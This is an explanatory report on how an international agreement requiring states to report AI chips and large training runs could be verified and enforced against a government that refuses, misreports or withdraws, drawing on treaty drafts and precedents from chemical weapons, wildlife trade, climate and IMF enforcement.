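# How an international AI compute or data-reporting agreement could be enforced against a state that withholds cooperation

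## What would the agreement require, and what counts as withholding cooperation?

An international compute agreement is a proposed treaty under which governments would tell one another about the hardware and large computing jobs used to produce advanced artificial intelligence. Compute means processing power, which for AI comes mostly from specialised chips that companies install by the thousand in data centres. Some proposals require only disclosure, while others would also limit what states may do. No binding agreement of either sort exists, so evidence about what happens when a government withholds information comes mostly from older regimes for nuclear material, chemical weapons, finance and the environment.

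### Compute, FLOP and thresholds

Developers create an AI model in a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output). They measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. To calculate this total, they multiply the number of chips by the operations each chip can perform per second, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the run's length in seconds.

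In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this calculation for the H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed, they need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP (a one followed by 22 zeros) and two years to reach 10^24. A data centre with 100,000 of them reaches 10^24 in under three hours.

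A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which an agreement's duties apply, so it determines who must report. A well-funded university laboratory owns roughly sixteen H100s, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, so a threshold of 10^22 FLOP would affect a great many countries. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would affect far fewer, since only about 30 models worldwide had been trained with more than that by 2025.

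The main reason to count compute, when the worry is about what AI systems can do, is that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it exists, whereas a developer can estimate the FLOP in advance. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capabilities and that compute is the available proxy. Compute also depends on physical hardware. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips, which come from a narrow supply chain: Nvidia designs the vast majority, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed to make those processors.

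The proxy becomes less accurate over time, though. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, so any threshold needs regular revision. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) in the United States raises a more basic objection, that arms control exists to count and cap weapons, while AI is a general-purpose capability and the contest is over its industrial inputs. This objection is stronger against caps than against disclosure, since a report on chips covers those inputs. The contest over inputs also suggests why a government might prefer not to report them.

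### The diplomatic position in late 2026

The United States and China, where most frontier development happens, said after a summit in Beijing in May 2026 that they would open an official dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. In September, around a second summit in Washington, they confirmed the dialogue and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which nearly match, though the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The two countries made no formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) pointed out at the time in *Before the first AI crisis*.

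An incident channel is a limited form of reporting duty, and even that lacks the rules it needs to work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said the US and Chinese governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one side notifies the other.

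When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) called "minimum guardrails" for AI, but left superintelligence undefined. The same day, Trump said that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The most specific outcome was an understanding that humans should take part in any military decision involving AI, but neither government had explained how it would work or who would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Neither side has published anything that obliges it to disclose chips or training runs.

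### Two designs for a reporting duty

Only proposals describe what such a duty would contain. Scher and colleagues wrote theirs as a full treaty text. The other useful design is a thought experiment in *Proving the Negative*, an article in the security journal War on the Rocks. Daley (2026) imagines a deal between Washington and Beijing and examines what would make it hard to verify.

| | Daley | Scher and colleagues |
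|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Mutual warning while development continues | A halt to progress towards superintelligence |
| Training runs | Declaration in advance above a threshold, with no number given; no run above it without declaration and monitoring | Report before any run from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP; prohibition above 10^24 |
| Chips | A joint secretariat compares records of chip use with chip inventories | A register of every cluster larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent within 120 days, with an update every 90 days |
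| Questions | No deadline given | Acknowledgement within 36 hours, clarification within 5 days |
| Inspection | "Managed access" when evidence points to a breach | Access to a suspected site within 24 hours, at most 20 times a year per state |
| Breach | The parties settle in advance what counts as significant and what follows | A council, at first only the United States and China, decides on the response |

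The two proposals differ most in how much a report reveals. Under MIRI's draft, a developer planning a run in the monitored band must give the agreement's technical staff access to all its training code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing before it starts. The commentary on the relevant article describes a duty to report but no need for approval, so the draft is not quite settled on this point. Daley wants the secretariat to receive as little as possible, in narrowly specified, tamper-evident records that show compliance and little else.

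Daley is cautious because the same cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who checks the size of one training run could also learn how fast the country can mobilise compute and where its bottlenecks lie. Daley compares this to the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Inspections gave assurance but also opportunities for espionage, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Data centres raise the same fear of spying, but the parallel is weaker on motive. Arms control between the superpowers rested partly on an acceptance of parity, and a state that expects a lasting lead in AI has little reason to give its rival warning. Daley assumes that rivals share an interest in warning but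 does not claim to show that they do.

### The example agreement

Daley's case, reduced to the duties a state could fail to perform, gives an example agreement that is simple enough to test. Each party would have to:

1. declare its stocks of AI chips, with their type and location, and keep the declaration up to date;
2. announce any training run above the threshold before it begins;
3. answer questions about its declarations within a fixed time;
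4. admit inspectors, under conditions that protect unrelated secrets, when the answers do not settle the matter.

Daley's proposal implies the first duty, because its secretariat needs inventories to compare records against. In the example, the secretariat becomes the agreement body, which receives reports, checks them and makes findings. Membership is open to all states, because Daley concedes that a real regime would depend on the other countries that host chips and cloud services. The example does not cap AI development. MIRI's path towards its much stricter treaty includes a similar stage, in which the two powers exchange data on their hardware and notify each other of major training runs.

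If the agreement required each state to declare only the chips on its own soil, it would leave a gap, because much computing happens outside the country that benefits from it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The forecast predates new American restrictions in November 2026, but the problem for the drafters remains. Malaysia, for example, would be responsible for reporting a Chinese company's run in a Malaysian data centre, but may know very little about it.

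### Five ways to withhold cooperation

Verification means checking whether a state's declarations are true and complete. Enforcement means imposing penalties or withdrawing benefits to bring the state back into compliance. Proposals for AI agreements cover verification in much more depth than enforcement. Scher and colleagues make clear that detection is not enough, because their methods for catching covert violations do nothing to prevent overt ones. How much verification and enforcement are needed depends on what the state is doing.

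The mildest case is a government that reports late or leaves things out because it lacks the capacity to do better. It may have no law that makes companies disclose their chips, and no office to collect the figures. Even a competent government will miss some chips. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A low reporting threshold would therefore produce many honest failures. These are still failures, and lateness does more harm in AI than in other fields. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification. MIRI's draft allows five, but a cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP four times in that period.

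In an open refusal, a government announces that it will not declare its chips or admit inspectors. Nobody has to detect the refusal, so the case goes straight to enforcement. The government will often justify its refusal, most likely by saying that the site is military, and because of the secrecy problem that Daley describes, this may be true. A state can also claim that it is unable to comply when it is really refusing. Offering technical help partly distinguishes the two, since a government that truly cannot count its chips has reason to accept.

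When a state files false reports, the difficulty comes earlier. The state may file on time and answer questions but leave a cluster off its list. Before other parties can consider a penalty, they must discover the omission and prove it to governments that may not want to believe it. False reporting is also the most likely choice for a state that wants to keep the benefits of membership while running an undeclared project.

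A state can lawfully withdraw if the treaty allows it, as arms control treaties usually do. A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can leave on 90 days' notice. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues found no ready precedent for that condition. Until the notice period ends, the state must still file its reports, and failing to do so is a breach. After that, it has no obligations under the treaty. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and later UN Security Council sanctions did not stop its weapons programme.

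A state that never joins the agreement does not violate it by withholding data. India, Israel and Pakistan, for example, never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. Members can still give states a reason to join, and the presumption in MIRI's draft against selling AI chips to any non-party is meant to do this. A state may also cooperate without joining. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits international nuclear inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest the same solution for AI, where Taiwan's absence would be far more serious because of its chip factories.

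### Three kinds of state

The same conduct means different things depending on which state engages in it. The hardest target is a great power with a veto and its own AI industry. Five countries (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each block a substantive decision of the UN Security Council, but only the United States and China also have an AI industry at the frontier. MIRI's draft would give them a second veto, since its council acts by consensus and could not order an inspection in either country over that country's objection. China's use of foreign data centres indicates that it is not wholly self-sufficient, but it does not simply rely on foreign suppliers either. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has remarked that Chinese buyers are ordering few of the Nvidia chips available to them while they build up their own supply.

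A state that such a power protects may have little AI industry of its own, but its patron can veto measures against it, sell it chips and buy its exports. The patron may also benefit from the missing reports if its own companies are renting the data centres that the smaller state declines to report.

Most countries belong to neither group and depend on imported chips. The American export rule of November 2026 covers some of them. It requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and aims to stop Chinese firms from reaching advanced American chips through third countries, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. None of the five has refused to provide a report, because nobody has yet been entitled to request one. If one refused, its suppliers could withhold the next shipment. The chips already in its data centres would keep working,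 but typically for only a few years before they needed replacing.

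## How would other states find out?

A false or partial report, unlike an open refusal, looks like an honest one until somebody compares it with other evidence. That evidence has to come from outside the agreement body's own files, which would contain only what the state chose to declare. Much of it is available only if the suspected state allows it.

### What a checker has to establish

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break an agreement must be monitored. (GPUs, originally graphics processors, are the most common AI chips.) Inspectors must then stop anyone from using monitored chips for a violation, make sure that newly made chips go only to monitored sites, and find existing chips that nobody has declared.

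The difficulty of each problem depends on how much compute a violation takes, which shrinks as algorithms improve. Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring known chips to become more expensive but not to fail, because inspectors check each chip individually and can have a whole site switched off if they remain unsure. Tracking new chips also remains feasible, since only a few factories make them. Hidden capacity becomes undetectable first, because a small data centre resembles a great many ordinary buildings.

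Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a verification system is roughly as good as its weakest part, because a government planning to cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. If hidden sites are the weakest part, inspectors could check every declared data centre perfectly and still miss a violation at an undeclared one.

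### Chip production and sales records

The most useful independent check on a state's chip declaration is the records of the companies that made and sold the chips. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a commentary in favour of a negotiated slowdown, proposes that governments force the leading producers to hand over detailed production and sales records, then compare the totals with the compute that states have declared. An importing country cannot block this check, because the records are in other countries. But a country that makes its own chips can withhold its producers' records, which matters for China as it builds up a domestic supply.

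Public figures already account for most of the world's frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use counts from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Of 20.2 million chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the rest belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace much of this remainder with more work, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That figure is a rough and very high upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

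Locating chips is harder than finding their owners. Epoch AI had identified facilities housing only about three million of the 20.2 million chips, or about 15 per cent. It looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a government with more resources would find more. Still, a sales record showing that a company bought 50,000 chips does not show which buildings they are in, and the example agreement requires states to declare locations.

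Sellers could check on their chips after delivery. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ways to check whether chips are still where they are supposed to be, whether the buyer is legitimate, and whether anyone is using them for a prohibited purpose. Avellar and Grunewald think the US export control agency, exporters or accredited auditors could be running such checks within about a year. They designed the checks for American export controls, but say they could also help monitor international agreements. An auditor who has to visit a data centre would still need permission to enter.

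### Satellite images and electricity use

Satellites can look for large data centres without anyone's consent because the cooling equipment is visible from above. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts (MW), the power draw of roughly 10,000 H100 chips. They rely on a single analysis, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. They acknowledge that this analysis shows detection is possible at that size but does not establish a lower limit, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

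Whether 10 MW is good enough depends on the agreement's compute threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that would prohibit training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each end of that range, assuming the chip speed used in MIRI's draft treaty.

| H100s in the cluster | Power draw | Appearance from above | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
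|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant too large for an ordinary building of that size | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 4 months | 320 years |

If the threshold is 10^27 FLOP, satellites can detect violations fairly well, because a cluster small enough to escape them would need more than three years for one training run. At 10^24 FLOP, a cluster a tenth of the smallest size satellites can detect would finish in under two weeks. A higher threshold is therefore much easier to police, but it also exempts more of the models that worried the drafters.

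These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government does try, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. A satellite image shows a building and perhaps its cooling equipment, which helps to check a list of chips, but whatever the site's size, it does not show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

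Electricity records can also help reveal a data centre, because data centres draw a high and steady load day and night. Utility companies hold those records, so investigators normally need cooperation inside the country. The records are also ambiguous, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines can have a similar pattern of use, and many data centres draw a large load. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW.

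### Intelligence and whistleblowers

National intelligence agencies can intercept communications, recruit sources and break into networks without the target's permission. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. But other governments have difficulty checking such evidence, and the agency that supplies it usually belongs to a rival of the accused. Baker and colleagues suggest that states with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since both have strong motives to do so. That might persuade a third country that someone is watching, but the country would still have no way to judge an accusation that the other side denies.

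A treaty can protect this kind of monitoring. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examined a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In ten clauses, states promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other national monitoring systems, and seven clauses prohibited concealment from those systems. All seventeen clauses were in bilateral treaties, including the main nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. A multilateral AI agreement with such a clause would be new. It would be useful because deliberately hiding a data centre would be a breach, whatever the data centre was for.

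People who work on a project may also report it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, so a secret project on that scale would require a great many employees to keep quiet. Employees can leak without their government's permission, but a whistleblower programme works best when verifiers regularly meet staff in private, and a government can forbid those meetings. The number of potential witnesses will also fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

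### Checks that stop when the state refuses

Outsiders need access to a data centre to learn what happens inside it, but a visit alone is not enough. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, an inspector standing beside a computer learns essentially nothing about what it is computing without special tools.

The AI Frontiers commentary proposes to solve this with "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. The companies already collect most of this for their own purposes, so the scheme needs no new technology, but it does need complete and continuing consent. If a government refuses access or later withdraws it, the commentary relies instead on export controls and sabotage, which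 might slow the other side's work but would not reveal what that work was.

Baker and colleagues want several methods that do not depend on one another, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to face the others. They describe six layers:

- security features inside AI chips that record what the chips have computed and sign the record
- devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips
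- sensors that measure power use and similar signs of activity, combined with a rerun of random parts of a declared training run to see whether the results match
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement rather than a layer because they consider them too easy to circumvent.

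This picture is more hopeful than the one in *How to Catch a GPU*, partly because it covers less. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of chips for months, and leave out the small clusters where Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail. They also acknowledge that much remains to be built. Lone researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading chip companies, and manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production. Replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips that Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion. Data centres could avoid part of this problem by adding external devices to existing chips, though both sides would have to trust the devices. Research on this trust problem includes *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which concerns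 a check on a cluster's network traffic that does not require a processor both sides trust.

A refusal removes most of these layers, because the chip records, copying devices and sensors are all in the state's own data centres and its government decides whether foreigners may interview staff. Only intelligence gathering and reports from any whistleblowers still willing to take the risk work fully without the state's consent. Other states would probably know roughly how many imported chips the country had and where its biggest sites were. They would know much less about what those sites were used for, so the duty to announce training runs would be almost impossible to check.

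### Why an honest state might refuse

A government that complies with the agreement may still have secrets to keep from its rivals. Daley's concern about what inspectors might learn in a data centre draws on the work of the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. They argue that arms control is so rare because the access that reassures an adversary can also expose weaknesses for it to exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst when states cannot see enough from outside and inspectors must enter places where permitted and prohibited activities go on together.

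How serious the problem is also depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how technology with both civilian and military uses affects the chances of arms control, and Daley borrows two of its cases. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to tell apart from anything civilian, so satellites can count them. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector who goes in to find out may also see valuable industrial processes unrelated to weapons. Daley puts data centres somewhere between the two because they are as conspicuous as silos, but what happens inside them is as ambiguous as what happens inside a fermenter.

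Reports that seem harmless can reveal a lot in combination. A series of compliance certificates may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures may show how reliable a country's computing base is. The receiving government can also store the data and analyse it later with better AI. Daley expects this to produce a vicious circle in which a state that fears exposure releases less data, its rival becomes less certain and demands more access, and that demand increases the first state's fear.

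The AI Frontiers commentary replies that inspectors would add little to what already leaks, because staff move between companies, researchers publish, and foreign intelligence services can steal much of the rest. This is plausible for commercial secrets but less so for clusters that also run intelligence or military work, which governments guard more closely. Few governments would hand a rival information just because the rival might be able to steal it. A state with no violation to hide is therefore still quite likely to refuse inspection, and other states could not easily tell its refusal from one meant to conceal a violation.

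### Reporting less, and proving it

Some reporting duties expose more sensitive information than others. Baker and colleagues separate declarations of who owns chips from declarations of what the chips are doing. Declarations of use can involve a company's models and algorithms, its most valuable property, while declarations of ownership mostly concern buildings and equipment. Ownership declarations could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. A state that refuses even to declare its chips therefore has a weaker excuse than one that turns inspectors away from a training run.

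For reports on use, the main hope is that a state can prove a fact without handing over the data behind it. In the approach described in a Lawfare article on a possible US-Chinese treaty, one country runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other receives only the result, with proof that the right program ran on the right data. The result might show only whether a training run stayed below the threshold. Chinese experts make the same case. Dong, for example, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University in Beijing, that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

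Confidential checks are possible today only on a small scale. Some current Nvidia chips have a feature called confidential computing, which protects data while the chip processes it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers this feature usable now for computations of low sensitivity, but expects that the most sensitive work would require governments and companies to invest heavily in secure data centres and checking equipment. One scheme in its *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) would need special hardware in each data centre, plus a separate centre, verified by both sides, to run the checks.

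Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of researchers from China and the West, are similarly cautious in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026). They treat verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure as complementary, and think verification could widen the scope for cooperation between the two countries. But they say that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both governments could accept will take more research and testing, with officials and industry involved. Daley is more doubtful. Recent work has measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley calls it "conjecture" whether this would hold across a whole agreement, against a state trying to extract secrets.

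Better cryptography would not rule out hidden clusters, because it can only prove things about the computing that a state submits for checking. It also depends on the state installing the system and letting it run. Narrow reporting can still remove one excuse, because a state that can answer a question without exposing its secrets cannot justify a refusal on grounds of secrecy.

### Should refusal itself count as a breach?

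Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, a refusal to cooperate can create a presumption that the state is violating the underlying rule. They add that an agreement could define refusal as a procedural violation. The two approaches require very different amounts of proof. For a procedural violation, the agreement body needs to show only that it asked a question it was entitled to ask and received no adequate answer by the deadline. For a presumption, it must also infer from the refusal that the state has an undeclared cluster or training run that nobody has seen.

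The argument for the presumption is that if silence carries a lighter penalty than a proven violation, a state with something to hide will prefer silence to a lie that someone may expose. The argument against it is that a state may refuse for honest reasons. This is a bigger problem for AI than for many weapons because so much legitimate but secret work shares the same machines. The presumption could also punish a state for a violation it did not know about. Baker and colleagues suggest that a host government's failure to report a violation in a data centre on its territory may indicate complicity, but the host may simply not have known, like Malaysia in the earlier example.

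It would probably be better to treat every unexcused refusal as a procedural breach, and to infer that the state is hiding something only if it has also turned down a safer way to answer. A government that rejects a visit but offers a confidential check has given others some reason to believe it. If it rejects both, and sales records show 50,000 more chips than it declared, the inference is strong. Baker and colleagues list intermediate steps, including requests for clarification, focused investigations, a temporary pause of the suspect cluster and partial penalties.

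No technical test can determine how much doubt is too much. Daley takes this point from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Opponents of a test ban treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject it, while supporters stressed how difficult cheating would be. If the parties wait for a real case before choosing a standard of proof, the accused state and its friends will argue for one that nobody can meet.

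States may also avoid requesting an inspection of a country that a great power supports. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that this has historically happened with challenge inspections, the kind that one state demands of another. They propose that an anomaly in the monitoring data automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to make an accusation. A missed reporting deadline could also be a trigger, and it would be harder to dispute than an anomaly because the agreement body could show that a report had not arrived without interpreting a satellite image or revealing an intelligence source.

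## What can the agreement's own body do?

When a state's report is missing or does not match the sales records, the agreement's own body handles the case first. Treaties tend to give such bodies similar steps to follow. The staff ask the state for an explanation. If the answer is inadequate, the governing council sets a deadline for correcting the problem and may demand a special inspection, which is a visit outside the routine schedule to settle a particular doubt. If the doubt remains, the members can find the state non-compliant and then suspend some of its rights under the treaty. After that, the body can do little except refer the case elsewhere, as the IAEA does when it refers a state to the UN Security Council.

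### How a case proceeds

Syria went through nearly all of these steps at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), the staff consulted Syria about gaps in its declaration but could not confirm that it was complete. Investigators then found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used there and any others it held, and to resolve the open questions. The Director-General reported in October that Syria had done none of this. In April 2021 the Conference, in which every member has a vote, suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold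 office.

The OPCW did this without a challenge inspection, its version of the special inspection. The Convention makes such an inspection hard to stop, because it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council's members vote against it within 12 hours. Yet Baker and colleagues note that no state has used one. An AI agreement body would also struggle to recruit inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

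### How voting rules decide the outcome

The vote on Syria was 87 in favour and 15 against, with 34 abstentions, according to DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog* (2021). The decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast, so 68 would have been enough. If abstentions had counted as votes cast, it would have needed 91 of 136 and failed. Under a strict consensus rule, any one of the 15 opponents could have blocked it.

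OPCW members are supposed to seek consensus first, so those who lose a vote can cite the lack of consensus to dispute the result. In a Security Council debate summarised by the UN (2021), a delegate complained that Western states had violated the longstanding practice of consensus and damaged the OPCW's credibility. The complaint gave governments that wanted to disregard the finding a reason to do so, though it did not restore Syria's voting rights.

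Other treaties make a finding less dependent on governments' votes. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, cases went to an enforcement branch of ten members who served as individuals. If they could not agree, a decision needed three-quarters of those voting, including a majority of the members from industrialised countries and a majority of the others. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), by contrast, governments' votes depend on their financial contributions. Expelling a member takes 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States, which holds more than 15 per cent, can block an expulsion alone.

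For an AI agreement, majority voting makes it easier to find a state in breach but may keep the most important members out. The United States and China are unlikely to join a body in which a majority of chip-importing countries could rule against them, and MIRI's draft avoids this problem by giving both a veto. As a compromise, plain facts such as a missed deadline could count as a breach unless a large majority voted otherwise, so the accused state would have to find allies rather than its accusers. An accusation of lying would still need a vote in favor.

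### Acting on incomplete evidence

The body will often have some reason for suspicion but no proof. Baker and colleagues set out a series of increasingly severe responses for such cases. The mildest is a request for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts that deals with ambiguities as they arise. Next comes a focused investigation, in which inspectors examine the suspect site or company more thoroughly than they could afford to everywhere, perhaps by checking a larger random sample of chips or interviewing more staff. The IAEA does something similar when it recounts all the material at a nuclear facility. This is slow and expensive, and the expense also gives a state a reason to keep its records in order.

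If doubt remains, inspectors could ask to see more than the treaty normally allows. A confidential test would usually output only a yes or a no. Inspectors could request more detailed results, though more detail would increase the risk of exposing algorithms or data. They could then ask for people as well as programs to examine the declarations, starting with the state's own employees. Foreign inspectors might eventually read the code itself, which would end confidentiality. In extreme cases, the body could demand that the state switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. This would have a high economic cost. It would show that no violation was continuing on declared chips, but would not rule out a hidden cluster.

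The last option is a partial penalty, or a penalty imposed with some probability. It is meant for a state that commits a significant violation through many small, ambiguous ones. Suppose a state leaves ten gaps in its declarations, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of being deliberate. A body that requires proof that a particular gap is deliberate will never act, although the chance that at least one is deliberate is 97 per cent. A penalty for each unexplained gap would discourage this strategy, but it would also punish some honest mistakes, so it should be small and easy to reverse.

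Most of these responses depend on the state's cooperation. A government that won't answer questions is very unlikely to switch off a data centre on request. Other members can impose partial penalties without its help if they have something to withhold from it.

### Five cases

Five older bodies have dealt with states that supplied missing, false or inadequate information, though in Russia's case the main breach lay elsewhere.

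| Body and state | Duty | Penalty | Time taken | Outcome | What the state stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CITES, eleven states | Annual wildlife trade reports, missing for three years | Members advised not to trade in listed species with the state | 60 days' warning | Eight filed in time, two soon afterwards, one not at all | Legal trade in listed species |
| IMF, Argentina | Accurate inflation and output figures | Censure | 18 months from breach finding to censure, then 45 months to its lifting | Partial progress, then full correction under a new government | Standing at first, later possibly loans, votes and membership |
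| Kyoto Protocol, Greece | A working system for emissions inventories | Exclusion from emissions trading | Three and a half months to a final decision, then seven months excluded | Greece repaired the system | Access to carbon markets |
| Montreal Protocol, Russia | End of CFC production by 1996, and data to show it | Export limits and conditions on aid | Seven months to a decision, then five years | Production stopped in 2000 | Aid and export sales |
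| OPCW, Syria | Full declaration of chemical weapons | Loss of votes and offices | Nine months from deadline request to suspension, then five years | No correction until the government fell | A voice in the organisation |

CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, has the simplest procedure. A member must report each year's trade by 31 October of the following year. If it misses three reports in a row without good reason, the Standing Committee recommends that all other members stop trading in listed species with it. CITES's *Submission of annual reports* (2025) covers eleven states that had missed three reports in a row as of November 2023. Eight sent the missing reports within 60 days. The secretariat announced trade suspensions for Brunei, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Somalia in January 2024. Saint Vincent filed the same day and Brunei by the end of February.

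Trade suspension works on states that have trade to protect. About 97 per cent of the species that CITES covers are in commercial trade, according to AP (2012), and suspended countries stood to lose millions of dollars. In 2018 CITES recorded that, for the first time, no member had missed three years of reports, but seven more states had done so by February 2025. Suspension also does little where government is weak. Afghanistan had been suspended since 2013, and Somalia had spent years under an earlier suspension, which CITES dated to December 2006.

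The three-year rule identifies missing reports but not false ones, which take far more work to expose. In 2026 the secretariat asked Cambodia for copies of all its export permits for long-tailed macaques, monkeys used in medical research, and received five samples. It could neither confirm nor rule out fraud, according to UA.News' *CITES reports minimal progress by Cambodia in controlling macaque exports* (2026). An AI agreement could copy the automatic count of missing reports, but with a limit of days or weeks, because an AI chip remains competitive for only about three years. The body running the agreement would face the same kind of evasion as soon as it asked for records of chip use.

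The clearest success is the Kyoto Protocol's enforcement against Greece. The Greek environment ministry relied on the National Observatory of Athens to compile its greenhouse gas inventory. That contract ran out in early 2007 and the ministry arranged no replacement, according to Energia.gr's *Greece Forgot About Kyoto for a Full Year*. The inventory due that April arrived in November. The enforcement branch of the Protocol's Compliance Committee voted eight to one to confirm a breach and exclude Greece from emissions trading (*Final Decision*, 2008). Greece had by then filed its next inventory on time, but the branch did not accept one punctual report as proof that the system would survive the next change of contractor. It required a plan and a review inside the country. Greece completed both, and the branch restored its right to trade in November 2008.

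A similar rule would suit AI reporting, since a government could hire outside consultants to produce one good chip count and then let the work lapse. Kyoto's procedure was fast by treaty standards, but a cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish about 90 training runs of 10^24 FLOP in the three and a half months it took to decide the Greek case. The branch could also enforce only the reporting duties needed to check emissions targets. When Luxembourg was nearly three years late with a broader climate report, the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee only expressed concern, according to its *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008).

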